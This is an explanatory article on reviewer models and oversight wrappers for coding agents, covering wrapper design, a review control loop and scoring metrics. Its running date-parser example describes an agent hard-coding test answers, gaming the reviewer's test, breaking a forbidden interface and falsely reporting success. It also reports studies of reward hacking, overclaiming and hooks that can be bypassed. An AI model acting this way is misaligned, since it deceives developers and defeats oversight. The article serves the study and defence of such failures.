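# Reviewer Models and Oversight Wrappers for Coding Agents

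## What reviewer models are and which failures they look for

A reviewer model is an AI system that checks the work of another AI system. In software, the system under review is usually a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that runs it. The agent reads a code repository, edits files, runs commands and reports when a task is done. The reviewer inspects the result and gives a verdict, comments or a corrected version. The software around the coding agent, called an oversight wrapper, controls when the review runs, what material the reviewer gets and what happens after the verdict. A wrapper might hold back a rejected change and pass the reviewer's comments to the agent for another try.

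Developers have two main worries about unsupervised agents. An agent can pass the check on its work without doing the task, which researchers call gaming. It can also fail to use something the user told it earlier, which is called context loss.

### From request to patch

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists files. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these steps. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, share this design.

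A coding agent's run produces a patch and a trace. The patch is the set of code changes that the agent submits. The trace is the full record of the run: steps, tool calls, logs, patch and closing summary.

Nothing in the basic loop checks that the task is done. The run ends when the model writes a message instead of calling another tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verification as a phase of the work, after gathering context and taking action, but the model decides what to verify.

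The usual outside check is a test, a short program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected answer. SWE-bench, a benchmark that takes its tasks from open-source projects, uses two kinds. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), fail-to-pass tests check that the patch resolves the reported issue, and pass-to-pass tests check that older features still work. Agents can see some tests while they work (visible tests), and evaluators withhold others to grade the result (hidden tests).

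A test covers only the cases its writer thought of. When the same study ran all of the developers' tests instead of SWE-bench's selection, the share of issues that counted as solved fell by 4.5 percentage points on average. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected good human work. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke different code or failed to fix the problem. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from real projects are also sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one particular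 change.

### The date parser

Suppose a company maintains a small library that imports bank statements. Other programs use it through a single function, which takes a file name. That function's name and arguments are the library's public interface. A developer asks a coding agent to add a date parser so that the library can read dates in whatever format a bank uses, and tells the agent not to change the public interface.

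The repository has three visible tests for the parser, with the dates "2024-03-05", "5 March 2024" and "05/03/24". The agent's first attempts fail on the third. It then opens the test file and writes a parser that passes all the tests by comparing its input with those three strings, returning the expected answer for each and giving an error for anything else.

The session continues for hours as the agent works on error messages and documentation. Near the end, the agent adds a second required argument, the date format, to the public function. Every outside program that calls the function will now crash. The tests still pass because none of them calls the function. In its closing summary, the agent reports that it added date parsing, that all tests pass, and that the interface is unchanged.

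### Gaming and honest mistakes

The hard-coded dates are an example of gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, and it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Gaming is usually called reward hacking when the agent exploits a reward during training, as the arm did.

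An honest mistake can produce the same test results as hard-coding. A real parser that handled all three formats but put two-digit years from the 1990s in the wrong century would also pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count every such case as hacking. It gives a second model the solution and both sets of tests, and that model flags only code that copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that could not work elsewhere. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, uses the gap between visible and hidden pass rates as its measure. The gap is easy to compute and may well track gaming over many tasks, but it cannot distinguish cheating from an honest mistake in a single patch.

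A definition of gaming doesn't have to settle whether the agent meant to cheat. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in November 2025 that for measurement, the evaluator's intent counts, not the model's. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines hacking by what the agent does. Writing code that returns the expected outputs for particular test inputs counts as hacking, but reading the test files does not. This definition suits a reviewer, which can inspect code and logs but cannot reliably determine motives.

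### Context loss and lack of ability

The broken interface rule has a different cause. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call, called its context window, and each tool call makes the prompt longer. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the text with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. This is called compaction. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that compaction may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A new session starts without the old conversation. Subagents, which are helpers that take on part of the task, also start without it by default.

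Context loss covers all of these routes, and also cases where a requirement is still in the prompt but the agent fails to use it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) examines a real session in which the agent had chosen an approach to its task that was exactly what the user wanted. Compaction removed that decision, and the agent's behaviour changed.

An agent that lacks the ability to do something will fail even with the instruction in its prompt. The date-parser agent was evidently able to leave the interface alone, since it did so for hours. A rough way to check whether inability caused a failure is to put the rule back into the prompt and repeat the step. If the agent now complies, ability was probably not the problem, although a single repeat proves little because agents vary from run to run.

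Context loss is harder to distinguish from plain disobedience. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of episodes in which developers corrected an agent. They use "context loss" only for earlier context that the agent did not carry forward, and put instructions that the agent clearly received but did not follow in a separate category. The second category is much larger (36.5% of episodes against 4.3%), though their labels for causes matched those of experts only 72% of the time. The developer whose interface has changed suffers the same damage in both cases, but the difference matters to whoever builds the wrapper, because repeating a rule may help when the agent has lost it and may not when the agent has ignored it.

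### Missing work and false reports

Gaming and context loss often both result in missing code. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this an omission in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They ran hidden tests on the results of 154 runs by an agent based on GPT-5.4. Of these, 101 failed, and 76 of those lacked something, such as a branch or a check.

One of their cases shows why omissions are hard to see. The task was to make a database lookup in Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a check that the value is in (True, False), and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through. The patch edits the right lines and looks sensible, and the missed case doesn't appear in it. This looks like an ordinary error, but a reviewer can't tell the cause of an omission from the omission alone.

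A false report is a separate fault from a failure in the work itself. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately and can also misdescribe work that succeeded. In one session, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every database command it was supposed to run. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled from real sessions.

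*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an agent can do about a gap in its work: admit it, leave it unmentioned, or claim that the work is complete. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files and checked the tool calls to see whether each agent had opened them all. In about two thirds of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, and only a fifth of those incomplete runs ended with an admission. This method compares the agent's report with the record of its actions, so it doesn't require a theory about intent. By this standard, "interface unchanged" is a false claim. If the summary had not mentioned the interface, the gap would have gone undisclosed, and a user in a hurry might still have concluded that the interface was unchanged.

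### What a reviewer could see

A reviewer that receives only the date-parser patch can see the three date strings next to their answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code that branches on sample inputs or expected strings as evidence of overfitting to visible tests. *TestJack* (2026) describes a mechanical check for this as part of a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks. The auditor extracts the text and numbers written into the patch, looks for the same values in the tests, and judges each match individually, since a common value such as 0 will often appear in both by coincidence. A reviewer needs the tests as well as the patch to run this check.

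The patch also shows the interface change, but adding an argument to a function is normal, so a reviewer without the original request has no reason to object. If a wrapper builds the reviewer's prompt from the agent's compacted conversation, the prompt could also lack the rule, because the rule was lost in compaction.

The trace adds the order of events, including the failed attempts, the agent opening the test file and the sudden edit that followed. *TestJack* treats such a sequence as supporting evidence only, which seems right because honest programmers read tests too. The trace also shows the developer's rule at the start and the forbidden edit hours later, but it may not show why the agent broke the rule. Codex's newer form of compaction produces an encrypted item, so an outside reader cannot check whether the rule survived compaction.

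The summary is the worst guide of all because it makes one misleading claim (date parsing added), one true but unhelpful claim (all tests pass) and one false claim. Guo and colleagues class everything in the agent's own words as testimony, along with the test output in its trace. They contrast testimony with execution evidence, which comes from checks that the review system ran itself. Two such checks would settle the matter here in seconds, one giving the parser a fourth date and the other calling the public function the old way.

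### From code review to reviewers with tools

Human developers have long reviewed each other's changes before adding them to a project. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) says one reason to add AI oversight at this step is that developers already know and trust this routine, so they don't need to be persuaded to adopt a new one.

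In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict human ratings of critiques, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that this model rated highly.

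CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, although those reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. It also reported more nonexistent bugs. The two results are connected, because a critique with more claims is more likely to include both real bugs and false ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone. These tests used short pieces of code with no repository to explore, so the task was quite different from judging a coding agent's patch.

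Later reviewers have tools. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written companion to the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could search the whole repository and run code. The second caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Such a reviewer, which OpenAI now uses in daily work, could find the date tests itself and try a date they don't include. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also watch for the less obvious risk that, because the same underlying model serves as both coding agent and reviewer, it might learn to write code that evades its own checks.

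Without review, the date parser reaches its user with passing tests and a false summary. The company can pay for a second system to check the work. That system may catch the hard-coded dates but miss the interface change, and it may sometimes reject a parser that was fine. The company could instead spend the money on a second attempt by the coding agent or on a few more tests. What does a second system add compared with unreviewed output?

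## How a review system around a coding agent is built

How much a reviewer helps depends partly on the wrapper around it. The wrapper's builder has to decide when the review runs, what the reviewer sees, whether it can run code, who does the reviewing and what effect the verdict has. Every option costs money, adds waiting time or lets some faults through. Claude Code and Codex each come with several kinds of review, which differ on nearly all of these points.

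### When the review runs

Claude Code and Codex both let users attach checks, known as hooks, to fixed points in the agent's loop. The program starts a hook automatically, so the check doesn't depend on the agent deciding to verify its work. In Claude Code, a hook can be a script or a call to a model. Codex currently runs only scripts, so a script has to call the reviewer model.

The earliest useful point for a review is just before an action. In an example from Anthropic, a hook searches each shell command for the words "drop table", an instruction to delete part of a database, and cancels the command if it finds them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer model that decides, at the same point, whether to allow actions that would otherwise need a person's permission. Only a review before the action can prevent damage, since a hook that runs afterwards can't undo what a command has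 done, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. But reviewing before each action delays every step, and the reviewer has to judge a single edit before the rest of the work exists.

Hooks that run before an action also have gaps. Codex can often perform a blocked action through a tool that the hook doesn't cover, so OpenAI calls hooks a guardrail and not a complete barrier. In Claude Code, a hook on the file-editing tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file through a shell command. For a check that must cover every change, Anthropic suggests scanning the files once at the end of each turn.

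A wrapper can also review between subtasks. Both tools can run a hook when a subagent finishes, and in Codex that hook can send the subagent back for another pass. Reviewing at this point catches mistakes before later work builds on them. A reviewer that checked the date parser before the agent moved on to error messages and documentation would have had a very small patch to read. But unfinished work has gaps that the agent may be about to fill, and a reviewer can't always tell these from real faults.

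A turn is all the work between the user's message and the agent's final reply. At the end of a turn, the task is supposed to be complete and the session is still open, so the agent can fix a fault without rereading all the code. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains Claude Code's `/goal` command, which reviews at this point. The user types a condition, such as "all tests pass", and a second model checks it after every turn. The drawback of reviewing this late is that a turn can last hours, and by then an early wrong decision may affect the whole patch.

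The last chance to review a patch comes when it becomes a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project's shared code. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the company's pull-request reviewer can run once when the request opens, after every later update, or only when someone asks. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, so reviewing ten updates to a pull request could cost around $200. The agent's session may also be over by then, in which case the developer's instructions are gone unless someone copied them into the pull request.

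### What the reviewer sees

The smallest sensible input for a reviewer is the diff, a list of the lines the patch adds and removes. It's short and contains none of the agent's arguments for its own work. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends giving the reviewer only the diff and a set of criteria, because such a reviewer "evaluates the result on its own terms". For the date parser, the criteria would have to include the interface rule, since the diff doesn't show it. Anthropic advises users who want to check a patch against a plan to name the work, the plan and what counts as a finding.

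The agent's copy of the original request may not survive compaction, but the wrapper can save the request for the reviewer before that happens. In both tools, a hook can run when the user submits a message and receive its text, so it could write each message to a file that the reviewer reads later. It needs to save every message because developers change their minds during a session, and a reviewer with only the first message would enforce rules that no longer apply.

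Permanent rules can go in the repository instead. Codex takes review guidelines from a file called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code takes project instructions from CLAUDE.md. Whether a rule has any effect can depend on how the reviewer uses the file. Anthropic's pull-request reviewer treats a new violation of CLAUDE.md as a "nit", its label for minor issues that needn't delay a merge. If the bank-statement library kept its interface rule there, the reviewer might well notice the new argument and still mark it as minor. A team can raise the severity in another file, REVIEW.md, but the version that runs on a developer's own machine doesn't read that file.

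A reviewer with access to the whole repository can check code that the patch doesn't touch, such as another function that relies on the changed one. This takes more time and more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). It would help only a little with the date parser, because the programs that call the public function are in other people's repositories.

The full trace is long and contains many of the agent's explanations, which may persuade the reviewer. A wrapper can filter the trace. Auto-review, for example, gives its reviewer a shortened transcript without the model's hidden reasoning.

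The agent's closing summary is the least reliable of these inputs and the easiest to get. When a turn ends, Codex passes the hook the agent's last message and the location of the transcript, but no diff. If a builder forwards only that message to the reviewer model, the model reviews the agent's summary of its work without seeing the code changes.

### Whether the reviewer can run code

Claude Code offers two kinds of model reviewer. A prompt hook sends the data it receives to a model in a single call. An agent hook starts a subagent that can read files, search the code and run commands, by default for up to 60 seconds and 50 rounds of tool use. Anthropic recommends prompt hooks when the data is enough for a decision, and agent hooks when the reviewer has to check the actual state of the code. It still labels agent hooks experimental and prefers plain scripts for production work.

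The `/goal` command is a wrapper whose evaluator reads the conversation but has no tools to run anything. Anthropic therefore tells users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. A good condition names the command that proves it has been met and lists what must not change while the agent works. If the date-parser developer had required the agent to print the public function's definition at the end, the evaluator would have seen the extra argument.

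Reading the output of the agent's commands takes little compute, since a small model can do it, but the agent still decides which commands to run and when. A test result from an hour ago may describe code that the agent has since edited. All such output counts as testimony by the standard of Guo and colleagues.

A reviewer that runs its own checks should do so in a separate copy of the project, because the patch may do harm when it runs and the reviewer's commands could alter the files under review. The project has to build there, with its dependencies and perhaps a database. The checks also take time. In one of Anthropic's examples, where the reviewer runs a project's tests, the time limit is 120 seconds instead of the default 60, and large projects can have tests that take far longer.

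A reviewer that writes new tests may misread the request and write a test that correct code fails. A human reading the failure could spot the mistake, but an unattended agent might change good code to pass the test.

### Who reviews

The simplest way to get a review is to ask the session that wrote the code whether it missed anything. Lecture slides from UT Austin point out that the session's earlier choices and explanations are still in the conversation, and agreeing with them is the easiest way to continue. The slides recommend giving the diff to a new session, with instructions to return only findings that someone can act on. The new session isn't necessarily more capable, but its context doesn't contain any earlier approval of the code.

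Anthropic gives Claude Code users similar advice. In its Writer/Reviewer pattern, one session writes the code and another reviews it, because a fresh session "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". Anthropic also says that a model's performance declines as its context window fills. After hours on the date parser, the original session would be less able to review a long patch carefully.

A drawback of separation is that the new session starts with only the task information the wrapper provides, and it has to read the relevant code from the beginning. If the wrapper doesn't pass on the interface rule, the reviewer has context loss from its first step.

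OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes a `/review` command in Codex. The user can have it review the difference from another branch, uncommitted changes, or a single commit. Another option accepts custom instructions, such as a request to focus on accessibility. The reviewer lists its findings in order of priority and doesn't change any files. It uses the session's model by default, but the user can set another. A reviewer that uses the same model as the writer may well miss the same problems, since whatever led the writer to misread a request could also mislead the reviewer.

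The reviewer can come from a different company than the coding agent. On 30 March 2026, for example, OpenAI released a plugin that lets users call Codex from inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Vaughan (2026), in *codex-plugin-cc*, calls the release unprecedented among AI coding tools. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, lists three uses: an ordinary review, a more sceptical "adversarial" review, and handing work over to Codex. The plugin uses the copy of Codex already on the user's machine, with the same settings and login.

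Users can also switch on a review gate, in which Codex has up to 15 minutes to answer ALLOW or BLOCK. A BLOCK holds up Claude Code. Vaughan describes the gate as experimental. The setup requires accounts with two providers and sends private code to both, because every review runs on OpenAI's infrastructure, as The Decoder notes.

A wrapper can use several reviewers. Anthropic's pull-request service runs agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. It then checks the suspected faults against how the code actually behaves, so fewer false alarms reach the developer. Guo and colleagues arrange their reviewers in stages.

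### What the verdict does

Many reviewers only give advice. Anthropic's service attaches comments to lines of the pull request and grades them by severity, but its result is always neutral, so it never stops a merge. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says approval is still "a human call". Codex also posts its findings as ordinary review comments. To limit their number, it reports only issues it grades P0 or P1, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Developers can ignore a mistaken comment, so it does limited harm. But if the agent is working unattended and nobody reads the comments, useful ones are wasted.

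A blocking verdict takes effect without anyone reading it, and teams can build one from an advisory tool. Anthropic's service records the number of findings at each severity in a form that a team's own script can read, so the script can refuse the merge if any are serious. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes a similar use of Codex among the automatic checks that a project runs on each change. Once the verdict is blocking, every wrong rejection delays good work.

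The third option is to return the findings to the agent for another round. The documentation misleadingly calls this "block" too. When a Codex hook returns "block" at the end of a turn, Codex sends the hook's reason to the agent as a new prompt instead of rejecting anything, and the agent keeps working. Claude Code does much the same, but after eight blocks in a row it overrides the hook and ends the turn. The code the hook objected to then remains in the developer's files, and the agent stops as if it had finished.

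More rounds of review don't always improve the code. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. An agent that acts on all of them adds unnecessary layers and writes tests for cases that can't occur. Anthropic suggests having the reviewer flag only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. For repeated reviews of the same pull request, it also suggests a rule that suppresses new minor findings after the first round.

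In the open-source agent OpenHands, a critic model predicts how likely the work is to succeed, rather than listing its faults. If the score is below 0.6, OpenHands sends the work back to the agent, at most three times by default. Users can change both the threshold and the limit. A higher threshold sends back more faulty work, but also more good work.

A reviewer can also repair the code. Claude Code's `/code-review` command applies its own findings if the user adds `--fix`, and a developer can ask Codex for a repair by commenting on the pull request. This saves sending the findings back to the author, but somebody should then review the reviewer's edits. Those edits can also be awkward to remove. For example, Claude Code's rewind command doesn't undo fixes from a review that ran in the background, so the developer has to use Git.

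Finally, the wrapper can ask a human, who may know things that aren't written down anywhere. But human attention runs out quickly. Anthropic says that when people approve an agent's actions one at a time, after the tenth approval "you're not really reviewing anymore". If a wrapper sent everything to a person, that person would probably stop reviewing carefully too.

The documented features combine these choices as follows.

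| Feature | When it runs | What the reviewer gets | What the verdict does |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `/review` in Codex (OpenAI) | On request | The diff that the user selects | Lists findings |
| Codex on GitHub (OpenAI) | On request, or when a pull request opens | The diff and the rules in AGENTS.md | Posts comments |
| `/goal` in Claude Code (Anthropic) | After every turn | The condition and the conversation | Ends the goal or starts another turn |
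| Agent hook at the end of a turn in Claude Code (Anthropic) | After every turn | The hook's data, the files and the output of commands it runs | Lets the turn end or returns a reason to the agent |
| Code Review for pull requests (Anthropic) | When a pull request opens, after each update, or on request | The diff, the codebase and the project's rules | Posts comments and never blocks |

### The control loop

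A wrapper for unattended work needs to join these parts so that every run ends in either an accepted patch or a question to a person. In plain pseudocode, a simple version looks like this:

```
request  = all of the user's messages, saved word for word
feedback = nothing

for round = 1 to 3:
    patch  = coding agent works on request and feedback
    result = reviewer checks patch

    if the reviewer crashed or ran out of time:
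        result = reviewer checks patch again

    if result is ACCEPT:
        submit patch and stop

    if result is REJECT:
        feedback = reviewer's findings
        go to the next round

    otherwise (UNCERTAIN, or a second crash or timeout):
        give patch and findings to a human and stop

after three rejections:
    give patch and findings to a human and stop
```

The limit on rounds keeps the two models from going back and forth indefinitely. The choice of three is arbitrary, and other systems use different rules. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn. Claude Code's `/goal` has no fixed limit, but it returns control to the user if the agent keeps answering the evaluator without using any tools. The loop also ends immediately if the evaluator declares a condition impossible. Limits multiply when one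 loop runs inside another. OpenHands lets users put an outer judge around the inner critic, and a judge with five rounds around a critic with three retries would allow up to 20 attempts.

The loop treats abstention and breakdown differently. If the reviewer crashes, one retry is reasonable because it may work the second time. If the reviewer abstains because it is uncertain, rerunning it on the same material will probably give the same result, so the loop goes directly to a person who can supply what is missing. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in Auto-review, where Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

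Most importantly, the wrapper never treats a missing review result as approval. The products don't work this way by default. If a Claude Code hook fails, the action usually goes ahead unless the user has set the hook to block on failure. A failed run of Anthropic's pull-request reviewer doesn't block the merge either, and it doesn't restart by itself. These defaults are sensible while a developer is watching, because a broken reviewer would otherwise stop all work. In an unattended run they would let unreviewed code through, so the wrapper also has to confirm that the review finished and that it covered the patch about to go out.

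### The date parser with two reviewers

Suppose first that the reviewer gets only the diff and can't run code. The agent submits its patch, and the reviewer rejects it because of the hard-coded dates. The reviewer doesn't object to the new required argument, which even looks helpful, because a parser that is given the format has less to infer.

In the second round, the agent writes a real parser for the three layouts in the tests. The parser can now read any date written like "5 March 2024", but it still gives an error for "5.3.2024". The reviewer has no information that the developer asked for every format a bank might use, so it accepts the patch as complete. The wrapper then submits code that handles too few formats and breaks every program that uses the library. The review process removed the crudest fault, but it required two reviews and a second attempt.

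A more careful reviewer might detect that a required argument can break existing programs and return UNCERTAIN because it can't determine whether the change is allowed. The loop would then pass the patch to the developer, who would immediately recognise the change as forbidden.

The reviewer now gets the saved request and a separate copy of the library in which it can write and run tests. The request requires that the parser handle any bank's format and that the interface stay the same, so the reviewer writes a test for each requirement. One test parses "17.11.2023", and the other calls the public function with only a file name. Both fail, so the reviewer rejects the patch and returns the two failures, including the date it tried.

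Including the date is a mistake because it lets the agent game the reviewer's test as it gamed the other visible tests. In the second round, the agent restores the old interface but also adds "17.11.2023" to its list of fixed answers, so the same test would now pass. The reviewer tries "18.11.2023" instead, gets an error and rejects the patch again. This time it reports only that dates with full stops fail.

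In the third round, the agent writes a general parser that passes the tests for both requirements. The reviewer then tries it on a statement from an American bank, which writes 5 March as "03/05/24", and the parser returns 3 May. This isn't clearly a bug, because the developer's own test expects "05/03/24" to mean 5 March, with the day first. The request doesn't specify how the library should recognise an American file, and the agent isn't allowed to add an argument for it. If the reviewer made up a rule and rejected the patch, it might reject what the developer wanted. It therefore answers UNCERTAIN, and the wrapper asks the developer which order the library should assume.

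## How reviewers are scored

On the date parser, the reviewer that could run tests did better than the one that saw only the diff, but one patch is not enough to rate either. Researchers therefore run a reviewer on many patches whose quality they already know and count its verdicts.

### Catching faults and rejecting good work

Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 patches, 100 of them faulty. It rejects 80 of the faulty patches and accepts the other 20. Of the 900 good patches, it rejects 180 and accepts 720. The common measures are all calculated from these four counts.

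| Measure | Formula | Result here |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Catch rate | Rejected faulty patches ÷ all faulty patches | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 |
| Miss rate | Accepted faulty patches ÷ all faulty patches | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20 |
| Over-rejection | Rejected good patches ÷ all good patches | 180 ÷ 900 = 0.20 |
| Precision | Rejected faulty patches ÷ all rejected patches | 80 ÷ 260 = 0.31 |
| Coverage | Patches accepted or rejected ÷ all patches | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 |
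| Risk | Wrong verdicts ÷ patches accepted or rejected | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.20 |
| Youden's J | Catch rate − over-rejection | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |

The catch rate alone isn't enough to judge a reviewer, because a reviewer that rejects every patch scores 100%. Its over-rejection is also 100%, so its J is 0. A reviewer that rejects patches at random also has a J of about 0, whatever share it rejects. A perfect reviewer has a J of 1.

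*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on Verilog, a hardware design language. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the faulty modules and rejected 59% of the correct ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 2%. GPT-4.1 therefore ranks above Haiku by catch rate but below it by J, with a J of 0.39 against Haiku's 0.95. The benchmark has a faulty and a correct version of every design, so Mahmud also counts how often a reviewer judges both versions correctly. A reviewer that rejects everything scores zero on this measure.

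Reviewers can also be too lenient. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review correct and incorrect implementations by coding agents. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect ones. The other three were much stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. No model had a J above 0.15, so the strict reviewers were hardly better than the lenient ones at telling correct code from incorrect code.

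Guo and colleagues count abstentions in the denominators of the catch rate and over-rejection, so a reviewer that abstains on a faulty patch gets no credit for a catch. Risk excludes abstentions, which lets a reviewer lower its risk by deciding only the easy cases. Risk should therefore be reported with coverage.

Even together, risk and coverage can mislead when most patches are faulty. Guo and colleagues' staged system had a coverage of 0.89 and a risk of 0.33 on 121 patches. But 89 of those patches were faulty, so a reviewer that rejected all 121 would have had full coverage and a risk of only 0.26. The system's weakness is clearer from its over-rejection of 0.66.

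### How common faults are

In the example above, the reviewer catches 80% of the faults, but only 31% of its alarms are correct. There are nine times as many good patches as faulty ones, so even a modest rate of over-rejection produces more false alarms than real ones. Only 20 of the 740 accepted patches are faulty, which brings the faulty share down from 10% to 2.7%.

With b as the faulty share of all patches, c as the catch rate and o as over-rejection, and with no abstentions, the general formulas are:

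```
precision                        = bc / (bc + (1 − b)o)
faulty share of accepted patches = b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − o))
```

A reviewer with a precision of 80% when half of the patches are faulty would have a precision of about 4% if only 1% were faulty. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision at a company whose agents fail more or less often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) calculates this effect for a group of recent models that reviewed short programs. If 30% of the programs were faulty, 12% of the rejections would be of correct code, compared with 35% if 10% were faulty.

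A reviewer that raises few false alarms can still improve accepted work only slightly. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on good patches and on faulty ones that had passed a benchmark's own tests. At medium effort, the model rejected 53% of the faulty patches and 6% of the good ones. If one patch in six is faulty, this reviewer raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

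Neither J nor risk accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. Measured by risk, the reviewer in the example is worse than having no reviewer, because it makes 200 wrong decisions and accepting everything would make 100. But it prevents 80 faults while raising 180 false alarms. Leaving aside the resources the review itself uses, the reviewer is worth having if a fault that gets through does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm. OpenAI weighs similar quantities in its formula for the value of a review comment. Shen and colleagues think accepting a faulty patch usually does more harm than rejecting a good one, and they recommend that researchers fix the weights before they see the results. Their recommendation seems right, since anyone who picks the weights afterwards can make almost any reviewer look worthwhile.

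### When a rewrite helps

Some reviewers return a corrected version instead of a verdict, so they are scored on whether the final code works. Let p be the share of drafts that pass before review, r the share of passing drafts that the reviewer breaks, and f the share of failing drafts that it fixes. The share that passes after review is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f, where the first term is the passing drafts that still work and the second is the failing drafts that the reviewer fixed.

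```
pass rate after review = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f
change in pass rate    = (1 − p)f − pr
```

Review helps only if (1 − p)f > pr, where p is the fraction of drafts that pass before review, f is the fraction of failing drafts the reviewer fixes, and r is the fraction of passing drafts it breaks. Equivalently, f/r must exceed p/(1 − p). When half of the drafts pass, f only has to be greater than r. At p = 0.9, f has to be more than nine times r.

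This condition is hard to meet when most drafts are already good. Suppose a reviewer fixes 40% of bad drafts and breaks only 5% of good ones. If 90 out of 100 drafts are good, it would fix 4 and break 4.5 on average, leaving the code slightly worse. The same reviewer would help an agent whose drafts pass half the time. A team that upgrades its coding agent should therefore test its reviewer again, especially because a better agent's remaining faults may be harder to fix.

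Published regression rates aren't always calculated the same way as r. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides regressions by the number of tasks, whereas r divides them by the number of good drafts. In one of the paper's comparisons, which had 116 tasks, the reviewer broke 13 of 106 good drafts, so r is 12.3% but the paper's rate is 11.2%.

Xiang and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether a change in pass rate could be luck. The test uses only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose a reviewer fixes 12 tasks out of 100 and breaks 5, raising the pass rate by 7 points. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven.

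For a reviewer that edits only what it rejects, f is the catch rate times the share of repairs that work, and r is the over-rejection rate times the share of needless edits that do damage. When Farrag ran the models' proposed edits, about 93% of the repairs to faulty programs passed the tests, and 17.5% of the edits to supposedly correct programs failed or didn't run. At those rates, the reviewer that catches 80% and over-rejects 20% would have an f of 0.74 and an r of 0.035, and would raise a pass rate of 90% to about 94%. Most of its needless edits would be harmless. The tested programs were short and self-contained, so repairs to a large repository are probably less reliable.

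### Where the correct labels come from

All of these measures depend on knowing which patches are faulty. Researchers get this from hidden tests, human labels, planted faults or model judges, and each source can make a reviewer look better or worse than it is.

Hidden tests take little compute to run and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but they can miss faults. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automated auditor to examine patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people had screened. The auditor wrote new tests that the project's own fix passed, and 26.8% of the agents' patches failed at least one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes such misses to tests that never run the changed code and to tests that run it but pass despite wrong behaviour. If researchers label these patches as good, they count a reviewer's report of a real fault as a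 false alarm.

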